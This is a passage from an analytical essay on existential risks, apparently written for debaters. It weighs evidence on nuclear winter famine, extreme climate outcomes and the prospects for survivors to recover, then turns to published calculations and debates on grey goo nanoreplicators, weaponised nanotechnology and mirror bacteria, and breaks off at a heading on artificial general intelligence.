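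Congress asked the US National Academies to review the question. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did no modelling of its own and did not say which group was right. It found the most uncertainty at the start, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, in how food systems and societies would respond. It also criticised some earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely. The report's own large scenario has 2,000 warheads. If each warhead produced as much soot as in the 4,400-weapon war, 2,000 would put about 68 million tonnes into the stratosphere, or less if many of them hit targets away from cities. At the report's launch, the Academies urged researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National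 Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

Ross notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He is much more critical of the laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, but he acknowledges that the university scientists have often had political aims too. Many of them hope their findings will make a first strike look suicidal. These interests are a reason to want better measurements, but they aren't evidence about how cities burn.

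The Los Alamos papers of 2018 and 2019 concern a war with a hundred small weapons. The doubts raised in them would lower estimates of the danger from a much larger war, but not to zero. If only a tenth as much soot reached the stratosphere as in the table's last row, the total would be 15 million tonnes, close to the second row, in which more than 900 million people have no food.

Newer work has not settled the matter. In 2026 Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter modelled a nuclear war on the border between Russia and Ukraine. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports their finding that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by up to 5 °C and the United States by up to 4 °C, and that the climate would take about six years to recover. But they assumed five million tonnes of soot in the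 stratosphere, a figure taken from the India–Pakistan studies, so their results can't show whether that figure is right.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford University security research centre's notice for a lecture by Toon. Toon also complains that no US federal agency has set up a research programme. A United Nations scientific panel expects to publish an assessment in 2027. Its work was still under way in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection by an international organisation of scientists.

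### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Even in the largest war in the table, the second year's harvests could feed about 1.4 billion people. Fewer might survive, because the estimate assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and that nobody fights over the food, and because harvests get worse in the third and fourth years. But the estimate also includes no new sources of food and very little help among survivors, so more people might live.

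In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people would live to the end of the second year. Australia would do far better because it depends heavily on wheat, and its wheat harvests in the model fell only slightly or even rose. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both might receive large numbers of refugees and would have to manage without much of the fuel and machinery they import. Still, to cause extinction, a war would have to starve everyone there, as well as every fishing community and remote island.

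Fallout is less likely to cause human extinction than people commonly think. Toon estimates that it would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions. In the Exeter study of a small war, people far from the fighting received a total dose of at most 0.9 millisieverts, according to Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*, a Russian news summary. That is well below natural background radiation. A war with thousands of larger weapons would spread much more fallout, and the National Academies' committee did not cover fallout in its review.

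Soot would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimated that the smallest war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. Estimated deaths from famine are far higher. The effects of the extra ultraviolet light on crops and wild plants could matter more, but nobody has yet worked them out.

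Toon says the number of deaths could be anything from zero to the population of the Earth. He compares nuclear winter with the darkness after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about three-quarters of known species. The comparison is a good reason for fear, although he calls the asteroid's effects more extreme. Humans are large animals that need a lot of food, a disadvantage they share with the dinosaurs, but they can store food, burn fuel for warmth and move to wherever crops still grow. On present evidence, a full-scale war could kill most of humanity but would be very unlikely to kill everyone directly.

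### Likely warming and the extreme tail

How much climate change threatens humanity's survival depends almost entirely on whether one looks at the likely outcomes or the worst ones. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) put expected warming by 2100 at 2.1 to 3.9 °C above pre-industrial temperatures on the course the world was then following. The central estimate was 2.4 °C if governments kept their pledges for 2030, and 2.1 °C if they also met their long-term targets. Warming in this range would kill many people and drive many more from their homes, but most of the world's land would remain habitable.

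The planet could warm much more if emissions are higher or if the climate reacts more strongly to them. Scientists measure this reaction by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and Kemp and colleagues put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 18 per cent. The IPCC has narrowed its range over time, and the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* cites this as a reason to think the most catastrophic scenarios are less likely. The review adds that thawing permafrost could release methane, and that the climate might pass tipping points after which changes sustain themselves.

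The most alarming possibility in *Climate Endgame* is the loss of the low clouds that shade large areas of ocean. In one set of simulations, these clouds suddenly broke up at a concentration of carbon dioxide that the world could approach by the end of the century, adding about 8 °C of warming. Kemp and colleagues call such feedbacks largely speculative, but they want researchers to study them for that reason, since a surprise of this size would matter far more than a small error in the central forecast.

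They also make a broader case for concern. Changes in climate played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions, and people are now adding carbon to the air faster than at any other time in the geological record. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. Under a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, that number would reach about two billion by 2070. Many of them would live in politically fragile countries, where crop failures, disease and state collapse could make one another worse.

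In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) objected that this scenario implausibly assumes a world in 2100 that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. Their more realistic high-end scenario leads to 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. They cite estimates that this would reduce world output in 2100 by about 2 to 15 per cent, but still expect average income in most countries to more than double.

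In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues accepted that such high emissions appeared unlikely, but argued that a strong climate response or longer-lasting moderate emissions could still produce the same temperatures. They also distrusted the economic models, which is reasonable because economists have no experience of a world 4 °C warmer from which to estimate its costs.

Their reply also includes a calculation based on five layers of risk: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer independently has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which leaves a five per cent chance of catastrophe. But the 99 per cent is an assumption, and at 99.9 per cent the chance of catastrophe is only about 0.5 per cent. The calculation also treats failure in any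 one layer as enough for catastrophe, although high emissions, for example, do harm only through the other layers.

Even the five per cent would be the chance of a global catastrophe rather than of extinction. *Climate Endgame* defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The paper asks whether climate change could lead to extinction, and has good grounds for saying that too few people study this, but it does not describe a sequence of events in which warming kills everyone.

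Some of their critics worried more about the effects of discussing catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues feared that it would encourage despotic policies and harm young people's mental health. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared that it would make people feel hopeless and do nothing. They may be right, but their concerns are not evidence about how hot the planet will get.

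### A runaway greenhouse

Bostrom's 2002 list of possible causes of extinction included runaway global warming. Venus probably had a runaway greenhouse in the strict sense. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Normally a hotter planet also gives off more heat to space, so the warming stops at some higher temperature. But an atmosphere thick with water vapour can give off only about 280 watts per square metre. If a planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps heating until its oceans have evaporated.

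The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. As the sun gets brighter, it should push the planet past the limit for a runaway greenhouse effect in about a billion years. Most climate scientists doubt that burning fossil fuels could set off a true runaway, because carbon dioxide traps heat but adds no sunlight. The possibility is still hard to exclude completely, since large changes in cloud could alter how much sunlight the planet absorbs, and models simulate clouds poorly in very hot, wet atmospheres.

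The distant past is reassuring on this point. About 50 million years ago, in the early Eocene, the air held much more carbon dioxide than now and the planet was roughly 10 °C or more warmer than before industrialisation. Earth kept its oceans, and mammals lived near the poles. *Climate Endgame* describes the IPCC's worst scenarios as a return to those temperatures by the next century. Such rapid warming would be dreadful for farming and wildlife, and parts of the tropics could become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, but large areas at high latitudes would probably remain habitable.

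### Whether survivors would recover

Premise 2 also requires the survivors to rebuild. The first reason to expect that they would is how many of them there would be. If 1.4 billion people survived a nuclear war, the world would have about as many people as it had in the late nineteenth century. At a growth rate of one per cent a year, the population would return to eight billion in less than two centuries. Even if only one per cent survived, as in Parfit's second-worst outcome, it would take less than five centuries at that rate. The survivors might choose to have fewer children, as the work by Alexandrie and Eden suggests, but a smaller population could still have science, industry and a long future.

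Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked. When the world had a few million hunter-gatherers, people in several regions independently invented agriculture without knowing it was possible. Survivors would inherit seeds, domestic animals, books, tools and plenty of refined metal. Many would know that germs cause disease and that a turning magnet can make electricity. This knowledge would be spread across thousands of towns, so a single disaster would be unlikely to destroy it all.

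There is some historical evidence that societies can recover from huge losses of population. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in a few years, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but churches, universities and states carried on throughout. However, the plague left buildings, tools and farmland undamaged, while a nuclear war would destroy industry and ruin harvests nearly everywhere at once. Kemp and colleagues treat the loss of a tenth of the world's population as having happened before and the loss of a quarter as unprecedented, so there is no historical example of recovery from a loss of four-fifths.

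The best-known argument against recovery is that people have already used up the fuels that are easiest to reach. The first industrial societies mined coal close to the surface, and survivors without modern drills and pumps might not be able to reach the rest, which could slow recovery a lot. But a good deal of coal remains in open mines, and survivors could also use charcoal, water power and scrap metal that has already been smelted. Nobody has shown whether industry could restart this way. The argument gets stronger with every decade of mining, so a collapse in 2200 might be harder to recover from than one today.

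Institutions might be harder to replace than fuel. Books are of limited use if people have no time to read them, and a modern hospital depends on power stations, chemical plants, banks and thousands of specialists. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that such systems are efficient but not resilient, so even a limited nuclear exchange could disrupt food, water and power far from any explosion. The National Academies' committee expected mass displacement, hoarding and perhaps the loss of civil liberties, although it also thought that undamaged regions could help others recover. These are good reasons to expect long and miserable disorder, but weaker reasons to expect it to be permanent, because people have built states many times after earlier ones collapsed.

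Further shocks are a more serious problem. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that people can manage in good times but not after a disaster. Climate change could be one for the survivors of a nuclear war. The soot would clear after a decade or so, but much of the carbon dioxide would remain, so farmers who had adapted to the cold would have to adapt to the heat. Large farming societies have existed only in the fairly stable climate of the past 12,000 years, and nobody knows how well people could rebuild them in a less stable one. New wars or epidemics might also strike before the survivors had recovered.

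The evidence for survival is therefore better than the evidence for recovery. Scientists can calculate how much food a cold year would produce, but for recovery they have only partial analogies and lists of advantages and obstacles. Given how many people would probably survive, and how much time they would have, eventual recovery still seems more likely than not after either kind of disaster, though no one knows enough about the aftermath of a full-scale nuclear war to say "very probably".

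### The case for putting the older risks first

The strongest case for ranking nuclear war and climate change above newer dangers holds even if neither would cause extinction. Nuclear weapons already exist, governments have plans and trained crews for using them, and a nuclear war could happen this year without any new scientific discovery. According to Toon, stockpiles are growing and more countries want nuclear weapons. How a nuclear war would destroy cities is also well understood, and the dispute over soot is about whether the famine that follows would kill millions or billions.

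Climate change is already doing harm through hotter, more frequent heatwaves and heavier downpours. More emissions will make these worse, and the effects will last for centuries because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. A debater who gives weight to timeframe and probability can therefore rank both nuclear war and climate change highly without claiming that either could end humanity.

The death tolls are large enough to matter on any moral view. If only people alive now count, extinction would kill 6.7 billion people and be about 1.25 times as bad as the largest war in the famine study, which would kill 5.3 billion. A danger that could kill everyone would then have to be at least four-fifths as likely as that war to deserve the same priority. If the war put 47 million tonnes of soot into the air rather than 150 million, 2.5 billion people would starve, and the danger would need to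 be only a little under two-fifths as likely as the war.

Someone who gives great weight to future generations has a different reason to worry about nuclear war: the survivors might never recover. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this after a full-scale war were one in twenty. The war would then carry about a twentieth of the long-term loss from extinction, in addition to the billions of deaths. If extinction is a million times worse than a catastrophe followed by recovery, that chance would be most of the reason to prevent nuclear war, and the war would outrank any direct cause of extinction less than a twentieth as likely as the war. People who rank AGI or grey goo higher therefore need to show that those dangers are likely enough, not just that most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

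## Grey goo and weaponised replicators

Premise 3 is that AGI and replicators could leave no survivors. For replicators, the claim goes back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined the omnivorous artificial "bacteria" of the grey goo scenario, and also artificial "plants" that could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. The leaves of these "plants" would be no more efficient than 1980s solar cells.

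In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000), who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made what he called a first attempt to quantify this threat. He assumed that someone could build the machines, and asked how fast they could consume the biosphere and whether people would notice in time to stop them.

### How fast replicators could multiply

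Freitas began with the simplest machine he could imagine that might digest living matter and copy itself. It has two mechanical arms and a small computer, contains about 70 million atoms, and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, about as much as the smallest living cells. Each arm would place about a million molecules a second, which suggests a copying time of roughly 100 seconds.

The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23 per cent of it is carbon. If replicators consisted mainly of carbon, there would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them. Suppose every new part goes to work as soon as it is finished, so that the population grows continuously. The time needed to convert the biosphere is then

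*t* = *τ* × ln(*M*/*M*₀),

where *τ* is the copying time, *M*₀ is the starting mass and *M* is the final mass. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the mass of one machine, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. Conversion therefore takes 76 × 100 seconds, or 7,600 seconds, which is a little over two hours. If a machine has to be complete before it starts work, the population needs 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, or about three hours.

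The starting mass has little effect on the total time. An attacker who released a kilogram of replicators would still need almost an hour. The copying time matters much more, because the total time is proportional to it. Machines that took a day to copy themselves would need 76 days.

Such a calculation gives the shortest possible time for a population that nothing holds back. Bacteria show how poorly it predicts what would actually happen. The fastest ones divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If a single bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kg and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would reach the same final mass in about a day and a half. No bacterium has done this in billions of years, because bacteria run out of food, can digest only some materials, and need the right temperature and acidity, and because other organisms eat them.

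Replicators might escape some of these limits. Designers could try to make them omnivorous, and no animal or virus has evolved to attack a machine with a diamond-like shell. But any replicator would still have to travel, find the right elements and get rid of heat.

### Wind, sulphur and waste heat

Replicators drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second would take about a month to reach the whole world from a single site. From 10,000 evenly spaced sites they would take six hours, and from a million sites 40 minutes. An accident would presumably start in one place, so the distance to be covered would be enough to make it take weeks rather than two hours. An attacker could avoid the delay by scattering replicators from aircraft beforehand.

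Shortages of some elements could also slow replicators. Sulphur makes up about four to eight per cent of the nanomachine designs that Freitas examined, but only 0.2 per cent of the human body, which he used as a stand-in for living matter. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, and at that rate conversion would take about three and a half days. A designer could probably avoid much of this delay by using less sulphur.

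The grey goo scenario concerns the biosphere because plants and animals would supply replicators with both carbon and usable energy. Ordinary rock couldn't sustain them, since it contains about 700 times less carbon than living matter and hardly any energy that a machine could use.

Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would give off about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would therefore give off a million watts per kilogram.

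In his simplified model of the climate, which leaves out greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the Earth's surface at an average of 281 K (8 °C). The surface would stay below 300 K (27 °C) only if the replicators gave off no more than about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, a little under a third of the power of the sunlight. They would reach that limit when they weighed 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the world's biomass. They would need about 17 more doublings to equal that biomass.

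From then on their total heat output cannot rise, so each time their number doubles, each must work half as fast, and the next doubling takes twice as long. The last doubling takes nearly four months. The earlier ones take half that time, a quarter and so on, which together adds nearly another four months. Freitas gives the total as about seven months.

That result depends on the temperature the replicators can tolerate and how much heat they produce. The table shows his minimum times for the last doubling, converted from seconds. The whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long.

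| Highest average temperature | 0.1 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 °C | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The machines might work at several hundred degrees, but the biomass they consume would not withstand that heat. Water boils at 100 °C, sugar caramelises at about 160 °C and wood can catch fire at around 230 °C. A replicator that only had to keep the biomass from boiling could finish consuming it in under a month, even at 100 MJ per kilogram.

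The left-hand column shows what would happen if replicators wasted almost no energy. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, but nobody has a design that would achieve it. Photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, uses about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon it captures. A machine that had to digest thousands of kinds of molecule would probably be wasteful, so the right-hand column is the more sensible guess for early machines, but the limit would be a thousand times weaker for the most efficient ones Drexler thought possible.

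### Whether anyone would notice in time

Freitas concluded that people could detect every version of the scenario early enough to respond. Fast replicators would produce enough heat to be detected. He wrote that replicators slow enough to warm the world by only 4 °C would need about 20 months, which would be plenty of warning. (That figure covers only the last doubling. Calculated in the same way as the seven months, it would be a little over three years.) Even slower replicators would have to outpace the regrowth of plants, which could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year. He recommended using infrared satellites to watch the Earth's surface for hot spots.

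Within days, readers on internet mailing lists found problems with this. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, imagined an attacker who spreads billions of seeds around the world before any of them starts to grow. The heat would then come from everywhere at once, leaving no hot spot to find. On Freitas's figures, the replicators would warm the world by 4 °C only once they had converted about 0.0001 per cent of its biomass, or five million tonnes. Six or seven more doublings, which would take about ten minutes, could then produce enough heat to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

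At that output, warming the whole atmosphere to 100 °C would take about two weeks even if no heat escaped into space or the sea, so the Earth would not boil in ten minutes. Leaves covered in working replicators would get hot much sooner. Finney's main point still holds, because defenders who waited for the warming would have only minutes before the number of replicators had grown seventyfold.

Another participant replied that existing sensors could pick up very small hot spots, and that with enough monitoring people would know the same day if anyone released such machines. That monitoring might have to be extensive. The most thorough system Freitas described would use 10²¹ microscopic robots to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that by the time anyone had built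 it, grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over".

McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned the heat limit. Replicators might pump heat away from where they were feeding, or do the delicate chemistry first and leave the rest until the surroundings got hotter. More importantly, they need not convert everything they destroy. A replicator that turned a tenth of the local biomass into copies and merely chopped up the rest would produce about a tenth of the heat, so destruction could spread ten times faster. In his view, the limit should be based on the least energy needed to kill living things, whereas Freitas had calculated the energy needed to rebuild them as machines.

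This objection is particularly serious for premise 3, which is about killing people. Freitas estimated that 42 grams of replicators already spread through a human body could kill in one second by destroying tissue. For eight billion people, that is about 340,000 tonnes, roughly a fifteenth of the amount needed to warm the world noticeably in Finney's scenario. To guard against such an attack, Freitas proposed that everyone carry about 100 billion tiny robots that would check every cell in the body once a day.

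Freitas's paper also describes a "gray dust" scenario that fits poorly with his reassuring conclusion. The replicators float in the air, get carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. After 1.85 days they could dim the sunlight by one per cent, which current instruments would detect. They would block nearly all of it by 2.0 days, so defenders would have about three and a half hours to respond after detection. In still air, dust that small would take about 16 years to fall 10 kilometres.

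He thought that more sensitive dust monitors could give earlier warning. The dust would stop multiplying exponentially once the sky was dark, because no sunlight would be left for more machines. Defenders could then lift 88 kilograms of robots carrying fine nets from each of a million sites and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. But they would have to build and position all this equipment beforehand.

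McCluskey's simpler point was that detecting replicators doesn't mean containing them. People often see a wildfire or an invading army in good time and still fail to stop it. The calculations therefore give some reassurance about an accidental release at one site, which would produce a hot spot and take weeks to spread, but very little about an attack by someone who had read them.

### Whether anyone could build them

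All of this assumes machinery that nobody has made. Drexler defended its feasibility in *Nanosystems* (1992), a much more technical book than *Engines of Creation*. He proposed that tiny rigid devices could position reactive molecules precisely, and so build objects in ways that ordinary chemistry, with molecules bumping into one another in a liquid, could not.

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Smalley argued that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every nearby atom, and that there would be no room for all the "fingers" needed to do it. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. In an exchange of open letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He argued that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in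 cells, already position molecules well enough to build complicated things. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so machines like them could make only what water-based chemistry allows, which does not include steel or silicon crystals.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler later complained that he had never proposed the kind of "universal assembler" that Smalley attacked, one able to make any possible object. Drexler had used the phrase in a heading in *Engines of Creation*, but he also acknowledged in the book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

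Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, investigated whether nanotechnology posed a risk of global catastrophe. None of the people it interviewed thought the exchange had settled the matter, according to its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015).

Official reviews didn't settle the question either. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, but Open Philanthropy points out that their report had only two pages on the idea. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it also found that nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would work, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste. Freitas's estimates of two hours and seven months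 depend heavily on his guesses about speed and wasted energy.

Open Philanthropy interviewed five people, most of whom found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. Two of the five were Drexler and Phoenix, the technology's leading advocates, and the investigator had worked with Drexler at Oxford, so this support is weaker than it sounds. The two physicists were more doubtful. Richard Jones of Sheffield did not see how anyone would get from soft, wet molecular machines to hard, dry ones, though he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds.

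Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes, whose tips are sharp enough to push or pick up a single atom. According to *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, he thought the technique would probably work for a fairly narrow range of materials. Researchers had so far worked mostly on flat surfaces, and nobody had built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling the path of every atom. To do so, they would also need to work much faster, correct mistakes and see what they were making. He thought that, on an optimistic view, they might build very small solid objects this way in about 30 years, but would have no way to scale up the process.

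The dates in the most optimistic forecasts have passed. Joy's *Wired* essay allowed 20 years for a breakthrough on assemblers, a period that ended in 2020. In 2015 Drexler thought that a well-organised research effort might produce desktop "nanofactories" within ten years, though he did not expect them that soon. Related fields have made progress. Physicists can place single phosphorus atoms at chosen points in silicon to make experimental quantum processors, and biochemists can fold DNA into boxes, hinges and moving arms. But as of 2026, no laboratory is known to have built a nanofactory, or any artificial machine that can feed and copy itself in the wild. The lack of such machines is consistent with Moriarty's estimate, which runs to the mid-2040s, and doesn't show that the technology is impossible.

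Grey goo would also be much harder to build than a nanofactory. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list of requirements from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the organisation that Phoenix helped to found. A single tiny machine would need:

- a way of moving through the environment
- a shell to keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals
- a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them
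- a digestive system that could turn whatever it found into simple ingredients
- the equipment to build a copy of itself from those ingredients.

Living cells do all of these things, so small self-copying systems are possible. But no cell can eat everything, and a general digestive system may be the hardest item on the list. A replicator that ate only one material would be easier to design. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger might come from machines that fed on something uniform and widespread, such as the world's 30 billion tonnes of road asphalt, tyre rubber, or the insulation on electrical wires. Losing all of these would be a global catastrophe, but nearly everyone would survive at first, and a great many people would still be alive at the end. The replicator that seems easiest to build therefore doesn't support premise 3.

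### Why an accident is unlikely

In 1986 Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to use swarms of small self-copying machines, much as brewing uses yeast. If factories worked that way, the machines could escape in an ordinary industrial accident. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argue that nobody would want to run a factory that way.

Their alternative is a nanofactory about the size of a desktop printer, in which huge numbers of specialised devices stay fixed in place and pass parts along as on an assembly line. The devices use prepared chemicals and follow instructions from outside. If one came loose, it would do nothing, because it would have no chemicals, no instructions and no way of moving. In Times Higher Education, Drexler described a heavy box with a cooling fan and rubber feet, which could no more move by itself than an office printer could.

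Such factories could still multiply very fast, which is why the title includes the word "exponential". A nanofactory could make the parts for another one, and people or simple machinery could assemble them. If this took a day, one factory could become about a billion (2³⁰) in a month. This would provide the economic benefits of self-replication without any machine that could survive in the wild. A free-living replicator would have to carry its own computer, shell and digestive system, which would make it a worse factory.

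This is a strong argument about commercial incentives. It also suited its authors, who wanted governments to support the technology and thought that talk of grey goo had damaged it, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. Car makers have no reason to build cars that forage for petrol, and the same reasoning applies to replicators.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went further and claimed that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point". That is too strong, though it may be true of a factory whose parts cannot function outside it. Someone who had deliberately built a free-living replicator for another purpose could still have an accident. Freitas worried about researchers who might try to evolve artificial life in hardware, and called for an immediate international moratorium on such experiments. The center itself worried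 about hobbyists, because people who write computer viruses often seem to do it for the challenge.

Freitas therefore favoured banning free-living replicators rather than all molecular manufacturing. He thought the broader ban would fail and would hold back work on defences. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. Bostrom lists several safeguards for replicators that people build anyway. Engineers could make them depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. A sensible civilian laboratory would use all of these safeguards. A laboratory developing a weapon might have to leave them out, since a weapon has to work outside a container and run on whatever materials are around it.

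Bostrom adds that a government might make its systems risky on purpose, because in a crisis a threat that could get out of hand may frighten an opponent more than one fully under control. Such an accident could happen only after someone had built replicators as weapons, so its probability depends mainly on whether anyone would build them.

### Replicators built as weapons

Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his rough ranking of sudden extinction risks, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. His reason was that a destructive replicator seems considerably easier to make than a defence against it. An attacker needs only one design that works, whereas a defender needs something like an immune system for the whole planet, able to recognise new designs and in place before the attack. He expected a period of vulnerability between the two inventions,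 when safety would depend on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. Like Joy, he thought this could be difficult, because the technology would not depend on rare materials or large factories.

Freitas was more optimistic about defence. He argued that defenders have several advantages while replicators are still multiplying. They can make their own machines in advance and in overwhelming numbers, and those machines only have to fight, while the attacker's also have to reproduce. Breaking a complicated machine is also usually easier than building one, as when a small missile sinks a large ship. But he thought that once the replicators stop copying themselves and begin to destroy, only the advance preparation would still be fully effective.

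The disagreement is largely about timing. Freitas may be right if the defences already exist, but his argument leaves open who would pay to cover the planet with them before anyone had seen a dangerous replicator. Joy thought such a shield would itself be so dangerous that nobody would deploy it. Phoenix, who is much less worried about grey goo than Bostrom, also expected attack to be easier than defence, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Bostrom's view therefore seems the safer assumption for the first years of the technology.

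A replicator that consumed the biosphere would kill the people who released it, so it would be useless as a weapon of conquest. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military or commercial value in grey goo and only limited value to terrorists, although someone might use it for blackmail. The people who might still use it are those who want everyone to die, those who make a threat and lose control of it, and those who don't understand what they have made. Phoenix still thought someone would probably try eventually.

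Such people exist, but they would need to solve an engineering problem that well-funded laboratories have so far failed to solve. They might avoid having to solve it themselves if nanofactories became common and they could download a replicator design, or if an AI system did the design work. Drexler proposed building "restricted" nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products. He told Open Philanthropy that it would be very hard to turn one of these into a general-purpose factory without already having tools as powerful as that factory. He thought the remaining problem of ensuring that nobody builds an unrestricted nanofactory was mainly one for institutions.

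States have a clearer motive for making weapons that do not replicate in the wild. Phoenix's examples include mosquito-sized machines that inject poison and devices that change the local climate by concentrating sunlight. Open Philanthropy was more concerned about new kinds of drone and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium. Drexler and Phoenix expected dangers like these well before grey goo.

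They could also make war more likely. Bostrom reports an argument that nanotechnology would be less stable than nuclear weapons. Each side would have a strong incentive to keep building up its forces, because factories that double every day would quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Each would also have a strong incentive to attack first in a crisis. Nuclear deterrence works, as far as it does, because each side knows roughly what the other has and that enough of it would survive a first strike to strike back. Phoenix doubted that governments could judge this for arsenals that changed from week to week. One country might also attack another merely to stop it from acquiring the technology.

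This is a plausible route to a terrible war, but most versions of it resemble nuclear war more than grey goo. Armies using poison drones would presumably aim them at enemies and stop when they had won, so such a war would probably leave survivors. The argument for extinction depends on weapons that keep going after the people who launched them have lost control or died. Free-living replicators would do this, but ordinary weapons from a nanofactory mostly would not. Writers who treat "nanotechnology" as a single risk often combine the likelier danger of an arms race with the deadlier danger of replicators, which makes the combined risk look worse than the evidence suggests for either one.

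### Mirror bacteria

The self-copying threat that biologists now take most seriously is a mirror bacterium rather than a tiny machine. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that such an organism might be very hard to stop. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and it might cause fatal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans. Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells,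 but the group concluded that nobody should do so without strong evidence that it would be safe. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which related work should continue. Mirror-image proteins and other molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Mirror bacteria would be slower and less destructive than Drexler's replicators. They would divide no faster than ordinary bacteria and would not turn forests into dust. They might not be able to kill every human being, since some people might survive in protected places and some species might resist infection. But they are much closer to existing technology. Chemists have already made mirror versions of some of the enzymes that cells use to copy genetic material, and the scientists who wrote the warning thought a complete mirror bacterium might be possible within a few decades, though probably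 not in less than ten years. The argument against accidental grey goo also does not apply to mirror bacteria. A nanofactory can be useful without containing anything that could survive outdoors, but a mirror bacterium would be a free-living replicator from the moment someone made it, and a single escape from a laboratory might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

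## Artificial general intelligence as a threat to human survival

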